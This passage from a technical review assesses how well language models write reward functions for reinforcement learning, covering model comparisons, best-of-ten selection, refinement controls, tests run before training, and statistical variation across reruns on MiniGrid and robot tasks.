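On KeyCorridor, the standard deviations were 44.3 points for Haiku, 21.8 for Opus 5 and 39.9 for DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues tested whether refinement improved each model's results, but they did not test whether the models differed. A rough calculation from their figures gives Opus 5 a 32-point lead over Haiku, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 66. Opus 5 probably writes better rewards for this task, but ten runs are too few to establish this. The evidence for a difference between Haiku and DeepSeek is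 much weaker.

Refinement raised the average in five of the six combinations, but none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Opus 5 on KeyCorridor came closest to significance, with four runs improving and six unchanged.

The prompt may matter as much as the model. With the shorter prompt, Haiku's first tries led to 58.3% success on DoorKey and 31.2% on KeyCorridor. The complete prompt raised both by about 21 points. With the complete prompt, switching from Haiku to Opus 5 added 12 points on DoorKey and 32 on KeyCorridor. These differences are all uncertain, but improving the prompt costs nothing per call.

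### Code that runs but gives the wrong answer

In other kinds of programming, models also write code that runs but is wrong. *FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,329 small problems about mathematical objects such as permutations and graphs. Each prompt described a rule in words and gave at most five examples. The model had to write one Python function, which the benchmark then ran on many objects the model had not seen.

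Ten of the eleven models produced runnable code for at least 99.3% of the problems. But the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a completely correct function for only 49.3%, and the smallest, Qwen2.5 7B, did so for 12.8%. Checking only whether code runs would hardly distinguish these two models.

About 86% of the problems ask for a number, which is also what a reward function returns. The rest ask for a new object, and every model did worse on these. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer for 65.8% of the hidden test cases on problems that ask for a number, compared with 50.8% on the others. These figures show that a successful run is weak evidence that code is correct, but they don't predict how often reward code will work, because a reward function doesn't always have to be exactly right.

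Some of the failures may come from the prompts. Five representative models, from the smallest to the strongest, scored below 5% on problems about set partitions and binary trees. Dan attributes this to the structure of these objects. But binary trees are a standard programming topic, so the prompt may also describe the input format badly. Anyone who gets useless reward code from several good models should check the interface description before trying a larger model.

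### Cheap models and the best of ten runs

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) argue in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that low-cost models can find reward functions as good as those from larger models. Their system, LEARN-Opt, gives the model a written description of the robot and its task. The model writes reward functions, and the system tests eight in each of five rounds by training an agent with each one. The model also writes measures of success, which the system uses to choose which function to improve next.

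Cardenoso and Caarls ran their main experiments on five robot tasks with GPT-4.1 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models at the time. They repeated the whole search ten times per task and judged the final rewards with measures they wrote themselves. The table compares the results with each task's built-in reward. The last column shows results from a version of the system that received their measure of success from the start.

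| Task and measure | Original reward | LEARN-Opt, average of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten | With supplied measure, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole: error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 6.88 |
| Fly to a point: distance (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged robot: speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid robot: speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 4.53 |
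| Open a cabinet: share of time open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The claim about cheap models is based on the best of ten searches. The average search did worse than the original reward on all five tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls acknowledge this and recommend running the search many times.

Picking the best of ten searches exaggerates how good a method is when its results vary widely. On the four-legged robot, the searches had a mean score of 5.30 and a standard deviation of 2.50. If the results followed a bell curve, the best of ten would on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 5.30 + 1.54 × 2.50 ≈ 9.2. The actual best was 8.07, so luck and selection could easily explain why it beat the original. The researchers also chose the best search by the same test results they reported, using measures that LEARN-Opt is supposed to make unnecessary.

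The researchers repeated the experiment with five other models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Qwen3, and with a mixture in which GPT-4.1 nano wrote the rewards and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the evaluation. The average search again did worse than the original reward for almost all the models, while the best of ten searches usually beat it on four of the five tasks. Only the mixture beat it on the humanoid task. The researchers didn't test any of the largest models available at the time, so the results can't show whether cheap models match them.

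The last column of the table shows that with a reliable measure of success, GPT-4.1 nano's average on the four-legged robot rose from 5.30 to 7.01, almost equal to the original reward, and the standard deviation fell from 2.50 to 0.41. Results on the flying task also improved a lot. The same model wrote the rewards in both versions, so the system's main weakness on these two tasks was apparently in judging them. Results on the other three tasks improved little or got worse.

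A low price per call also saves little when testing each reward requires training an agent. Ten searches, each with five rounds of eight candidates, require 400 trained agents per task. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 466 model calls in their three-model comparison cost $9.49, about two cents each. A cheaper model therefore costs more overall if it needs even a few more training runs to find a good reward.

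FindStatBench provides better evidence that a cheaper model can perform about as well as a more expensive one. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved 49.25% of the problems for $2.83, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 49.29% for $22. The price difference matters more when a model supplies preferences or goals, which can take thousands of calls, than when it writes code.

### Separating size from other differences

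Large models often differ from small ones in release date and training as well as size. The best available comparisons separate these factors only partly:

| Factor | Comparison | Result | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, labelling NetHack messages | Larger models led to more success | Few, but only one task |
| Size | gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters, FindStatBench | 43.8% and 49.3% solved | Few |
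| Training on code | Qwen3-Coder 480B and the general Qwen3 235B, FindStatBench | 34.8% and 37.8% solved | The coding model is twice as large |
| Training to reason | gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 235B, FindStatBench | 43.8% and 37.8% solved | Developer, size and output limit |
| Release date | Llama 2 7B (2023) and Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | No valid reward code, against runnable code on nearly every FindStatBench problem | Developer and type of problem |

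Larger models seem to do better, but by less than one might expect. Making gpt-oss six times larger raised its score by 5.4 percentage points. Dan gained almost as much, 4.9 points, with Qwen3 235B by showing it the examples its code had failed and asking it to correct the code once. The corrected code was better on 385 problems but worse on 274.

Training on code did not help in the one close comparison. The larger, code-specialised Qwen3 model solved fewer problems than the general one, and the gap was widest when the answer had to be an object instead of a number. Designing rewards requires understanding the task as well as writing code, so a model's score on ordinary programming tests may be a poor guide to the quality of its rewards.

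Training a model to reason probably helps. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it beat several models that don't, even though they are many times its size. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two gpt-oss models differ from the others in many other ways. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Opus 5 ran at a high effort setting and DeepSeek ran with thinking turned on, so it is hard to separate the effect of reasoning from those other differences.

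A low token limit can also make a capable model look incapable, because the model may use all of its tokens (pieces of words) on hidden reasoning before it writes an answer. With a limit of 1,600 tokens per reply, this happened in 36% of cases for the larger gpt-oss model and 46% for the smaller one. GPT-5.4 mini had the same problem. A second attempt with a limit of 6,400 tokens produced programs for 567 of the 671 problems where it had given none, although only 62 of those programs were fully correct. The same problem may explain some of the 14 DeepSeek replies that lacked a reward function.

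The effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, is the hardest to assess because none of these experiments compares a model before and after it. DeepSeek failed to follow instructions when it used forbidden imports, but a retry fixed this. Llama 2 7B was already a chat model, so instruction tuning alone was not enough to produce valid reward code in 2023.

A model's release date may matter most for whether its code runs at all. One model with seven billion parameters wrote no valid reward code, while another of the same size, released about a year later, wrote runnable programs for nearly every problem. The two were tested on different tasks, and code for MiniGrid's arrays may be harder to get running than a function with one input. Even so, reports from 2023 that small models cannot write working code are no longer a reason to rule them out.

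A better experiment would give the same DoorKey and KeyCorridor prompts to several sizes of one model family, with reasoning on and off. It would also need more than ten functions per model. If 52% of one model's functions work and 84% of another's do, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 32 functions from each. Nearly all the expense would come from training the agents rather than generating the functions.

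### Familiar and unfamiliar environments

A model may write good rewards for MiniGrid because it understands the description in the prompt or because MiniGrid was in its training data. Wang and colleagues could not determine whether the training data for their three models included MiniGrid's code or descriptions of it. It quite likely did, because MiniGrid is a popular open-source library.

Prior knowledge helps in NetHack, a game people have written a great deal about. Klissarov and colleagues removed every hint about good play from Motif's prompt, so Llama 2 had to judge what was good for the player without guidance. The resulting reward still worked well on the score task. Adding back one sentence of advice improved it significantly, so even a model that has knowledge of a game benefits from advice in the prompt.

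A language model can judge what is desirable in a game without knowing exactly what will happen next. For example, it can prefer an open door to a closed one without predicting the whole screen. When Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues asked a language model to predict the next observation, it was right 65% of the time on web pages, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack, yet preference labels led to useful rewards in all three.

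The researchers also altered Wordle, a game in which a player guesses a hidden word and colours show which letters are right. Their version, Eldrow, changes what the colours mean. In ordinary Wordle, the model's preferences had correlated almost perfectly with the value of each situation to a near-optimal player, but in Eldrow they correlated very poorly. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the correlation.

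The model's trouble with Eldrow may have come from relying on memory or from following wrong instructions. The prompt for ordinary Wordle explains the usual colour code, so if the researchers left that text in for the first Eldrow test, the model was given the wrong rules. In either case, describing the actual rules fixed the problem.

Changing names without changing rules can have much less effect. When Dan removed references to the source database from the FindStatBench prompts, Qwen3 235B's share of correct answers changed by less than one percentage point. But the mathematical descriptions stayed the same, so the model could still have recognised well-known problems.

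The model seems to have recognised some of the problems. On three classical ones, prompts without examples produced perfect functions. When Dan added five correct examples, accuracy on the hidden cases fell to between 0.06% and 12.7%, and the new functions failed even on the examples in the prompt. Dan suggests that the examples drew the model away from the standard method. So if a model already knows an environment well, a short prompt is worth testing as well as a detailed one.

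A simple test in MiniGrid would be to change DoorKey so that a ball opens the door and the key does nothing. A model that uses the description should reward picking up the ball, while one that relies on memory or the usual meaning of a key would reward picking up the key. A second version could keep the rules but change the numbers that represent the objects, to test whether the model uses the interface it is given or one it has memorized.

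More training might supply knowledge that a prompt can't. PaliGemma's labels had led to only 15% success at sweeping an object into a hole, and the model had a perplexity of 16.03 on descriptions of the task's images. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. At a value of 16, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words each time.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues trained PaliGemma further on images from the task with captions written by GPT-4o. About 100 pairs and a few passes over them were enough to greatly improve the agents' success. PaliGemma lost little of its general ability on four standard tests of image understanding, and it improved on one of them.

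Training PaliGemma to control the robot directly by imitating an expert could also improve performance, but whenever the gain was significant, the model lost some of its general knowledge. That loss may be acceptable if only the robot task matters. Training on captions is better for a model that has to label situations from many tasks.

The captions came from GPT-4o, a larger model, so this is partly a way to transfer its knowledge to a model that is cheaper to run. It would not help in an environment that GPT-4o also describes incorrectly. A person would then have to write or correct the captions, which would take a few hours for about 100 images.

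## Testing and repairing a generated reward

Even the best of these models occasionally writes a useless reward function, and a person who reads the code may not notice. Tests can find most of the bad ones. Training an agent takes much longer than any other test, so it should come after the cheap ones:

| Test | What it can find |
|---|---|
| Run the code in a sandbox | Crashes, endless loops, and attempts to use files or the network |
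| Try dummy observations, then recorded ones | Errors that occur only in some situations, and results of the wrong type |
| Check the fields and action numbers | A colour read as a state, or "drop" confused with "toggle" |
| Score stored trajectories | Rewards that pay more for failing than for succeeding |
| Train an agent briefly (a probe run) | Functions that don't help the agent learn |
| Compare the shaped reward with task success | Agents that collect extra rewards without doing the task |

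If a reward function fails, the model can revise it, or the designer can discard it and ask for another. Wang and colleagues compared these options on nine MiniGrid tasks and four robot tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, mostly with ten runs per method.

### Tests that need no training

A sandbox keeps untrusted code from affecting the rest of the computer. Wang and colleagues give the generated function only a few of Python's built-in commands, such as `abs`, `min` and `len`. This restriction prevents most accidents, but it doesn't stop an endless loop, and malicious code can often get around it. An example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs code in a temporary folder and stops it after three seconds. According to a comment in the example, a production system also needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits, network isolation and a security review.

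A generated reward function can be tested on a dummy observation, which has the right format but arbitrary contents. If the function fails, Wang and colleagues' system sends the error to the language model, which gets up to three retries. The same test can check that the function returns what the interface requires, here a finite number and a dictionary. Testing on recorded observations can reveal errors that a dummy observation does not. For example, the field `carrying_type` in Wang and colleagues' interface is empty until the agent picks something up. Code that always treats this field as text would pass a dummy test in which the agent holds a key, but crash on the first real step.

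A program can also list the fields and action numbers that a reward function uses and compare them with the documentation. This catches an invented field but not a mix-up between two valid numbers, as in the earlier example where the function used the number for drop instead of toggle. To catch that mistake, a designer can replay an episode in which the agent opens the door and check that the score rises at exactly that step.

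### Reward flooding and other failure types

When Wang and colleagues examined functions written from their shorter prompt, they found two recurring problems and a rarer one:

- **Reward flooding:** small rewards at every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing.
- **Misunderstanding the environment:** the function reads a field that doesn't exist or confuses the actions. For example, it might treat MiniGrid's action numbers as compass directions, although 0 means "turn left" and 2 means "move forward".
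- **Weak shaping:** the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This is hard to distinguish from an agent that fails to learn for some other reason.

One reward function for DoorKey 8×8, where an episode can last 640 steps, gave a bonus of 0.02 for every forward step. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives an example of a direct solution that takes 18 steps, for a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 18/640 ≈ 0.975. An agent walking in laps has to turn at the corners, but if three of every four actions are forward steps, it collects 480 × 0.02 = 9.6 in bonuses over a full episode, about ten times the reward for solving the puzzle.

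Discounting reduces the advantage of walking laps over reaching the goal but doesn't eliminate it. At γ = 0.99, the laps are worth about 0.75 × 0.02 / 0.01 = 1.5. Reaching the goal on the 18th step is worth 0.975 × 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.82, plus at most 0.33 for forward steps on the way. The agent trained with this function did walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

With a bonus of 0.01, the direct solution would yield more reward than the laps. But an agent that has never reached the goal would still learn to walk laps first, because the bonuses are the only rewards it has found. Rewarding only changes in a potential avoids this problem, because the agent gains nothing by walking a loop.

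A designer could find this flaw without training an agent, by comparing the function's totals for two stored trajectories. The function gives a full episode of laps 9.6 and the 18-step solution less than 1.4, which is the wrong order. CARD, the system in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), uses a similar check. It trains an agent with the model's first function and stores the trajectories. After each revision, it checks whether the new function ranks them correctly, and trains another agent only if it does. Otherwise, it tells the model that the revision may have made the function worse. In DoorKey, the agent may never produce a successful trajectory to compare, but a person can easily produce one by playing.

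### Reading a probe run

Wang and colleagues use probe runs of 500 episodes in MiniGrid, compared with 3,000 for full training. If the agent succeeds in at least 95% of episodes, the system keeps the function. Otherwise, it checks for three warning signs:

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Possible reward flooding | Average shaped reward above 0.5, success below 20% |
| Shaping may be too weak | Average shaped reward below 0.1, success below 10% |
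| Learning has stalled | Success between 10% and 70%, with under 5 points of improvement after more than 1,000 episodes |

The last warning cannot appear in a 500-episode probe, and the first, the flooding warning, can be a false alarm. Suppose a function gives a reward of 0.5 once for the key and 0.5 once for the door. An agent that reliably opens the door but seldom finds the goal averages just over 1.0 per episode with a low success rate, so it triggers the flooding warning even though it has learned most of the task.

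These conditions also assume that the agent receives the bonuses directly. With potential-based shaping and a φ that is never negative, the extra rewards in a failed episode add up to zero or less. The flooding warning would then never appear, and almost any function would look too weak if its agent kept failing. The model might then make a bad potential larger. It would be more informative to record how often the agent picks up the key and opens the door, and whether φ rises at those moments.

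In one DoorKey 8×8 run, the model revised its function three times:

| Version | Main features | Success |
|---|---|---|
| First | One-time bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, plus 0.01 per step for holding the key | 29% in the probe |
| Second | No payment for holding the key; a bonus for getting further to the right than before | 67% in the probe |
| Third | One-time bonuses of 0.5 and more rewards for exploring | 78% in the probe |
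| Fourth | No exploration rewards; 0.3 for the door and a penalty after 60 steps without moving | 99% after full training |

The first version could flood the agent with reward, because the agent could hold the key for hundreds of steps without using it. The increase from 78% to 99% is harder to interpret, because the last agent trained for six times as many episodes as the agents in the probes.

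The model also revises the function after the third probe, and this fourth version goes to full training without being probed. This is risky because revisions can make a reward worse. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance fell during Eureka's search on 23% of the Isaac Gym tasks. In three quarters of those cases, the model had changed only the weights. It is safer to probe every version and keep the best one.

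### Where refinement helped and where it didn't

The table gives Wang and colleagues' average success rates over the last 100 episodes when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the functions. Reacher and FetchReach are robot-arm tasks.

| Task | No extra reward | First function | After refinement | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
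| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (key, door, box) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze (hidden key) | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| LavaGap (cross a strip of lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find the goal) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom (six rooms) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
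| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

The largest gains came on DoorKey 8×8 and KeyCorridor, which have a clear sequence of steps to reward and are too hard for PPO alone. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no extra reward. A rough calculation from the standard deviations suggests that the first reward functions hurt performance on both tasks, while the smaller losses after refinement could be due to chance.

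The hand-written reward also lowered success on FourRooms, so the language model may not be the cause. The task has no key or door, and a designer has to guess which movements count as progress. No method exceeded 1% success on BlockedUnlockPickup or MultiRoom. A probe run can't identify a good reward function if every agent scores close to zero.

### What the controls leave of the claim

The comparison between first and refined functions isn't entirely fair. During refinement, the model also received a written list of common failure types, and the agents trained for up to 4,500 episodes in total, including probes. Wang and colleagues therefore tested several alternatives:

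| Method | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| First function, 3,000 episodes | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| First function, 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Revised using only the success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using those numbers and the fixed list of failure types | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Best of three first functions | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Full refinement, with warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

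Longer training made no difference on DoorKey but explained much of the gap on KeyCorridor. Agents still needed a shaping reward, because without one their success rate after 4,500 episodes was only 4.7% on DoorKey and 12.9% on KeyCorridor.

Showing the model the numbers and asking for a better function helped little, and on KeyCorridor the result was no better than the first function. Adding the fixed list of failure types raised success on KeyCorridor by 59 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Adding the warnings about a particular probe run raised success by another 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but neither difference was statistically significant. Nearly all of the DoorKey difference comes from a single run, which reached 1% success with the list alone and 100% with the warnings.

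Best-of-three selection had the same training budget as refinement. The model wrote three functions independently, and the system fully trained an agent on the one that did best in a 500-episode probe. Selection achieved most of the gain on DoorKey and matched refinement on UnlockPickup, at 24.3%. Refinement had a higher average on KeyCorridor, but with ten runs per method, that difference could also be due to chance.

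The list of failure types can be given to the model before it revises its code. In the comparison of three models, the complete first prompt already contained the list, and no gain from refinement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The test had little power in the most promising case, Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where only four of the ten runs changed. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would be in the same direction one time in eight, so the p-value could not have been below 0.125 even before correction.

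With the same complete prompt, Wang and colleagues also combined selection and revision. Haiku wrote two functions, and the system probed both and asked for two revisions of the better one, without any warnings. It then probed the revisions and fully trained an agent on the best of the four. This method used the same number of model calls and episodes as full refinement, but averaged 98.4% against 94.6% on DoorKey and 61.7% against 46.5% on KeyCorridor. Neither difference was significant, but the higher averages may come from probing every version before choosing one.

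The evidence supports giving a model a list of common mistakes, testing several reward functions and discarding the bad ones. It doesn't show that diagnosing a particular failure works better than trying another function.

### How much the results vary between reruns

KeyCorridor's 86.7% also looks too high. Wang and colleagues repeated the default procedure on this task in five smaller experiments of three to five runs each, which averaged 35%, 40%, 53%, 55% and 71%, or about 50% overall. The gap between 86.7% and 50% is large even for such variable results, and its cause is unclear.

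Another experiment, in which the researchers switched off one warning at a time, shows how misleading three runs can be. Without the warning about stalled learning, success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18%. That warning could never have appeared anyway, so the 53-point drop must have been chance. Without the flooding warning, success rose to 100%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of false alarms, which is plausible, but the 29-point rise is smaller than the chance drop and could also be chance.

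The same caution applies to the test in which agents did better on KeyCorridor without written descriptions of events. Wang and colleagues suspect, based on the generated code, that the descriptions can lead the model to write rules that are too specific, such as one that gives a reward only when the text contains an exact phrase. Without the descriptions, the functions relied more on the agent's position and what it was carrying, which are harder to misread. On DoorKey, the model could infer each stage from what the agent was carrying, so removing the descriptions made little difference.

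### How many functions to try

When an agent fails, the reward function may be bad or the training run may have been unlucky. To separate these causes, Wang and colleagues took five generated functions and trained an agent with each one under the same five random seeds, for a total of 25 agents per task. The table divides the variation in the results by source:

| Task | Which function the model wrote | Random seed | Remainder |
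|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes cases where a function works with some seeds but not others. All of these shares are rough because there were only five functions and five seeds. The 95% interval is 66% to 100% for DoorKey's 96% and 0% to 90% for KeyCorridor's 50%.

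On DoorKey, one probe run per function is enough, and any remaining budget should go towards more functions. The ten first functions had an average success rate of 58.3% with a standard deviation of 47.3 points, so most of them worked almost every time or almost never. If 58.3% of functions work, the chance that three all fail is 0.417³ ≈ 7%, so the best of three should succeed about 93% of the time, which is close to the measured 92.3%. With five functions, the expected success rate would be about 99%.

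On KeyCorridor, where the first functions averaged 31.2%, the same calculation predicts 67% for the best of three, and the measured figure was 60.1%. Reaching 95% would take about eight functions, if the probe could reliably identify a good one. Longer probes may be more reliable. Success was 40% with 500-episode probes and 100% with 800-episode probes, but again with only three runs each. A better prompt reduces the number of functions needed because more of them work on the first try.

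One short training run on Hopper gives little evidence of how good a reward function is. Running each function several times, or training for longer, would be a better use of the compute.

Testing every candidate reward equally is also somewhat wasteful, since some are clearly hopeless after a few episodes. *ORSO* (2024) balances exploring more candidates against spending the remaining interactions on those that look promising. The method assumes that at least one candidate is nearly as good as possible, so dividing the budget better won't help if the model has misunderstood the task in every version.

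### Screening functions before training

A model asked for many reward functions often writes nearly the same one several times. URDP, a system by Yang and colleagues, removes these duplicates before any training. It splits each function into parts, such as a reward for approaching an object and a penalty for moving too fast. It then counts how often each part appears across all the functions, treating two parts as the same if their similarity, as text or in meaning, is at least 0.95. A part's uncertainty is low if it appears in every function and high if it appears only once.

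If two functions have the same parts, URDP keeps one of them and uses Bayesian optimisation to tune its weights. In DoorKey, eight functions that all reward the key and the door but differ in the size of the bonuses would become a single candidate. URDP gives functions with unusual parts more rounds of tuning. On a task with a simulated robot hand, performance fell when the researchers removed a rare penalty on rotation speed, so rarity is not a reason to discard a part. CoUR, the later system that also measures similarity, instead has the model rewrite the uncertain parts.

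URDP trained 52.4% as many agents as Eureka to reach its best rewards. That figure gives equal weight to three groups of tasks of different sizes. If each of the 35 tasks counts equally, the figure is about 61%. The saving comes from the whole system, including the better tuning of weights. Removing only the screening increased the number of agents needed for similar results on the six tasks shown, so the screening seems to contribute.

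As with CoUR, a mistake that every version shares gets the lowest possible uncertainty. Screening can therefore reduce the number of probe runs but can't replace the check against known states.

### When success is the wrong thing to measure

Comparing reward with success only works if the environment provides a success signal. Hopper and HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, reward the agent at every step for moving forward and have no finish line. Wang and colleagues' system therefore recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot ran, while the average reward on HalfCheetah was about 2,000. These numbers triggered the warning for reward flooding in every round, and the model removed parts of the reward that had been working.

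The researchers then replaced the warning with a check on the trend. The new system compares the two halves of the probe run and reports a problem if the return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. The false alarms stopped, but the agents hardly improved:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | 1,864 | 453 |
| First function | 2,190 | 485 |
| Refined with the false alarms | 2,040 | 525 |
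| Refined with the trend check | 2,215 | 472 |

The differences between the generated rewards are small compared with the spread between runs, so there is no clear evidence that the false alarms harmed the final agents either. On Hopper, training with the task's own reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 raised the return from 453 to 882. The agent mainly needed more training, and testing new rewards used up episodes that could have gone towards it.

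### Watching the agent

A policy can also reach a high success rate without doing the task as intended. In an example from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot has to walk up to a package and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package at the target, which counted as a success. Eureka's summary of the reward's parts contains only numbers, so the language model could not detect the throwing.

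The RDA system uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks and write several reward functions. It trains an agent with each function, then gives GPT-5 the reward values and images of the agent's behaviour. GPT-5 scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. RDA keeps the function with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises both the subtasks and the code. This continues for five rounds.

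In the package task, the model identified that the robot was leaning on the box with its upper body. It changed the subtask to require contact with both hands, then multiplied the reward for moving the box by a measure of two-handed contact, so the robot earned nothing for moving the box any other way. The robot was already reaching the target every time by the second round, but a rating of how well it followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search.

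The table compares RDA with Eureka, both using GPT-5 and the same training budget. ManiSkill has 12 table-top tasks for a robot arm, and HumanoidBench has four tasks for a whole humanoid robot:

| | ManiSkill, followed instructions | ManiSkill, success | HumanoidBench, followed instructions | HumanoidBench, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | 52% |

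On the humanoid tasks, RDA's agents followed the instructions better than Eureka's but succeeded less often. This is partly expected, because RDA selects reward functions by how the behaviour looks, while Eureka selects them by success. GPT-4.1 gave the ratings in the table, and there were no human ratings to compare them with, so a behaviour that both GPT models misjudge would go unnoticed.

Lee and colleagues also added RDA's features to Eureka one at a time, on the package task and one other. Showing the model the agent's behaviour raised the instruction rating from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 55% to 83%. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised success to 100% but hardly changed the rating. Success also rose with the number of reward functions per round, from 20% with one to 51% with two, 90% with four and 100% with eight.

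Testing eight functions in each of five rounds requires training 40 agents, which is a lot for a small project. Watching videos of an agent is most useful when it can pass the success test in a way the designer would reject, like the NetHack agents that hallucinated the Oracle. In DoorKey, the agent can reach the goal only by using the key and the door, so counting those events would give most of the information a video could.
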